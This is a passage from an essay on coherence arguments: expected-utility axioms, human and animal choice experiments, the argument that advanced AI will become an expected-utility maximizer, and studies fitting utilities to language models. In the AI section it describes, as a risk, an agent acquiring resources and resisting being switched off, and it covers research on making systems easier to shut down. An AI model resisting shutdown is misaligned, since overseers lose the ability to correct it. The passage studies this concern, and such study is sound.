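The researchers then added up the expected value of each person's 72 choices, discounting future payments at 5% a year. By this measure, people who were inconsistent about time earned $213 more than those who were consistent, and people who violated expected utility earned $112 more than those who didn't. The difference between the highest and lowest totals was $1,159. Adjusting for how much risk people took hardly changed the $213 gap but reduced the $112 gap to $56.

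I don't think this shows that breaking the axioms pays. Most of the 553 people got their label from a pattern that expected utility theory allows. They faced two choices:

- $60 for sure, or an even chance of $120 and nothing
- $60 for sure, or an even chance of $80 and $40

Someone who takes a sure $60 in one choice and the gamble in the other can satisfy all four axioms, though Berg and colleagues treat her as a violator unless she is neutral about risk. Suppose her utilities for $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 are 0, 50, 60, 75 and 80. An even chance of $0 or $120 then has an expected utility of 40, and an even chance of $40 or $80 has 62.5. She therefore prefers the sure $60 to the first gamble and the second gamble to the sure $60, because she is cautious about large gambles but likes small ones. Some of the other participants did break a rule that follows from the axioms, for example by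 preferring a gamble to a sure sum but preferring the sure sum to the same gamble with better odds.

Patience and a willingness to take risks also raise the totals. Berg and colleagues explain that the consistent people scored badly because most of them were consistently impatient or consistently cautious. Someone who always took the option with the higher expected value would have scored best and been perfectly consistent. So competition for the highest average earnings works against caution and impatience, whether or not they are coherent. It would push the cautious chooser to give up the sure million for an even chance of $3M, but it would push just as hard on someone who satisfies every axiom and takes the sure million because each extra million matters less to her.

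Results for beliefs are similar. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied economists' beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. According to Arkes and colleagues, the consistency of these beliefs had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Natural selection can even favour cyclic choices. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer in which an animal foraging in winter must avoid both starvation and predators. Patch A has the least food but no predators. Patch B has a little more food and patch C has the most, and both carry the same tiny risk of being killed. At some levels of stored energy, the animal has the best chance of survival if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. If its later prospects did not depend on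 which patches were on offer, each patch would give it a fixed chance of survival, and ranking the patches by that chance could not produce a cycle. The value of a meal must therefore depend on which patches are on offer. The animal's choices between patches are cyclic because selection has made it coherent in pursuing a single aim, survival.

### The argument about advanced AI

Much of the recent debate concerns artificial agents, because developers can shape a system's behaviour far more thoroughly than a market shapes a trader's. Thornley states the argument, which he rejects, roughly as follows:

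1. Unless an agent is representable as an expected-utility maximizer, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as expected-utility maximizers.

The conclusion is a prediction, not a claim about what the agents ought to prefer. It matters to people who worry about AI because an agent that consistently pursues some goal may acquire resources and resist being switched off, both of which would help it achieve almost any goal.

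Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known case for this view. One of his examples is a hospital that spends inconsistent amounts on saving lives. Suppose it pays $1M to save one patient but refuses to pay $500,000 to save another. It could have saved the same number of lives for $500,000 less by saving the second patient instead of the first. If the hospital cares only about the number of lives and the money, it has followed a dominated strategy, even though nobody exploited it.

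Yudkowsky adds that if people can easily predict that a system will waste something it wants, a strong enough optimization process should remove the waste. A sufficiently optimized system would then *appear* coherent to us, because we could not predict where it would go wrong. It could still violate the axioms in ways that are too subtle for us to notice or that waste nothing.

The hospital example assumes that one life counts the same as another, so the hospital can compare its options before anyone criticizes it. The graduate who cannot rank law and the clarinet has no such common measure, but she can still avoid dominated strategies by following Thornley's policy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that the mistake in premise 1 is harmless. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem shows that the agent risks pursuing dominated strategies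 unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley rightly answers that Completeness and Transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Premise 2 is also less secure than it looks. A system might be exploitable in principle but never meet the situation in which it would lose, and removing every such weakness could take more resources than it saves. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales concludes that the argument fails, although he thinks that seeing how it fails helps us decide how to model advanced systems.

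Katja Grace defends a weaker claim, that coherence arguments imply a *force* toward goal-directed behaviour. A system with conflicting aims will sometimes undo its own work, as the company with three chief executives did, and whenever the system or its developers notice this, they have a motive to settle the conflict. The force may be weak, and other forces may oppose it. Unlike premise 1, this claim can be true even though some incoherent agents never lose anything. But it gives no prediction about those agents, because if an agent's aims never interfere with each other, there is no waste to notice. Grace also doubts whether incoherent agents have more reason to become more coherent than to become less so, and this doubt applies to the part of the force that comes from the agent itself.

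### What training rewards

Training can still change an agent that already avoids sure losses, even though it has no dominated strategies for developers to remove. In reinforcement learning, developers score each result numerically and adjust the system to make higher-scoring results more likely.

Suppose developers train a system that starts with the graduate's preferences. If they score law at 3 and the clarinet at 2, training will teach the system to choose law. If the scores are equal, training gives it no reason to favour either career, and it can go on choosing either. Any pressure to fill the gap in the system's preferences therefore comes from the developers' decision to score one career above the other, and it would exist even if nobody could ever lead the system into a loss.

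Training would also change the cautious chooser. If her score is the number of millions she wins, averaged over many attempts, the even chance of $3M scores 1.5 and the sure $1M scores 1. The 1/3 chance of $3M scores 1 and the 2/3 chance of $1M scores about 0.67. She would therefore learn to take the gamble on $3M both times, which satisfies Independence. But this depends on averaging all her results. If the developers averaged only her worst tenth, training would make her care about how bad results are spread over the possibilities, and could lead her to violate the axiom.

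Thornley accepts that systems trained in the standard way may turn out to be representable for reasons unrelated to coherence arguments. He also thinks developers could deliberately train systems to have preferential gaps. A system with no preference between shutting down now and later would have no motive to give anything up for a delay, so the gap might make it easier to switch off. He reported that he and his co-authors had experimental results suggesting that this approach was promising. He adds that systems that are not representable can still be dangerous.

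Training also affects only the situations it covers and those to which the learned behavior generalizes. A system that has learned to choose consistently between investments may not do so between careers.

### Fitting a utility function to language models

Researchers can use language models to check how coherent trained systems are in practice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it preferred, requiring it to answer A or B. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

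They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a language model chooses x 84% of the time, for example, the averages differ by about one unit of the combined spread. The utility model predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately. Cycles among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest ones, whereas a model that settled each pair by tossing a coin would produce cycles 25% of the time.

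This is good evidence that the larger models' choices among these outcomes were mostly transitive, but the other axioms received weaker tests:

- **Completeness.** Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively a model chose. No model could say that it had no ranking. When GPT-4o was undecided, it tended to answer A in either order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. The researchers counted this as indifference, but a preferential gap could produce the same answers. Slightly improving one outcome, as with the graduate's signing bonus, would help to tell them apart.
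- **Independence.** They compared a model's utility for a lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes, and found that the difference shrank as models became more capable. This bears on the axiom, but a small average error could still hide a reversal like the cautious chooser's, which one would look for with pairs like the Allais choices.
- **Continuity.** A model in which every outcome has a finite utility leaves no room for absolute priorities, so a good fit counts against them only for the outcomes and chances that the researchers included.

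The numbers also differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities because they come from how reliably a language model picks one outcome over another, not from an agent's choices between gambles. The lottery test matters partly because it checks whether the two kinds of number agree.

The results also do not show that losses made the larger models coherent. The researchers compared finished models of different sizes and did not exploit any of them during training. They found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suggest that the models acquired them from overlapping training data. A model that has learned a fairly consistent ranking from human writing would have few preference cycles even if it had never lost anything because of one.

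### Whether the preferences are stable

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, reworded them or put them after unrelated software logs, and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that these changes leave the model's task the same. They asked models to make choices as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, and compared the answers with those the models gave when asked the question on its own. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

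When the models compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty or democracy, changing the task significantly changed their choices in 37% of the 300 comparisons between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least, with 15. So the more capable models were not more stable across tasks. In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the ranking stayed broadly the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

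None of this has to violate an axiom. A model may treat "saying this in a news article" and "saying this in a video" as different outcomes, as the dinner guest distinguishes between taking the last apple and taking one of two. But if it cares only about the lives and makes real trades in both settings, its changing exchange rates can lose lives. Suppose it counts one life in region X as equal to two in region Y when it writes news, and to about five when it writes a video script. It could give up five lives in Y for one in X while writing the script, then give up that one for two in Y while writing news, for a net loss of three lives in Y. Mazeika and Trhlik and their colleagues collected separate choices and did not offer the models trades like these, so their results suggest how someone might exploit a model but do not measure how often that would happen.

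Fitting a single ranking can also conceal instability. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models answer less consistently when the order of the options is reversed or a statement is negated. It recommends checking for stability, then using a statistical method similar to Mazeika's to combine the noisy choices into one ranking. This is a sensible way to find out what a model tends to favour. But such methods produce a ranking even when the choices contain cycles, so the evidence about Transitivity lies in the choices the ranking fails to predict.

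### Whether the preferences guide anything else

A utility function might fit a model's choices very well but have little to do with what the model does when it isn't asked to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They fitted utilities to each model's choices about countries, religions, animals and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of further choices on average.

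They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead told a model how important it was to do well, the resulting entry won 76.8% of the time against one written without that encouragement.

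The models may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real, but they did not ignore this part of the instructions altogether. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

The result gives Meacham and Weisberg's point about Holmes some practical support. A utility function closely predicts each model's choices, so on the usual reading of the argument about AI, each model should work harder for what it ranks higher. The models did not, at least on writing tasks with imaginary prizes. So even if training makes a system's answers more coherent, we cannot assume that it also gives the system a goal that it pursues in the rest of its work.
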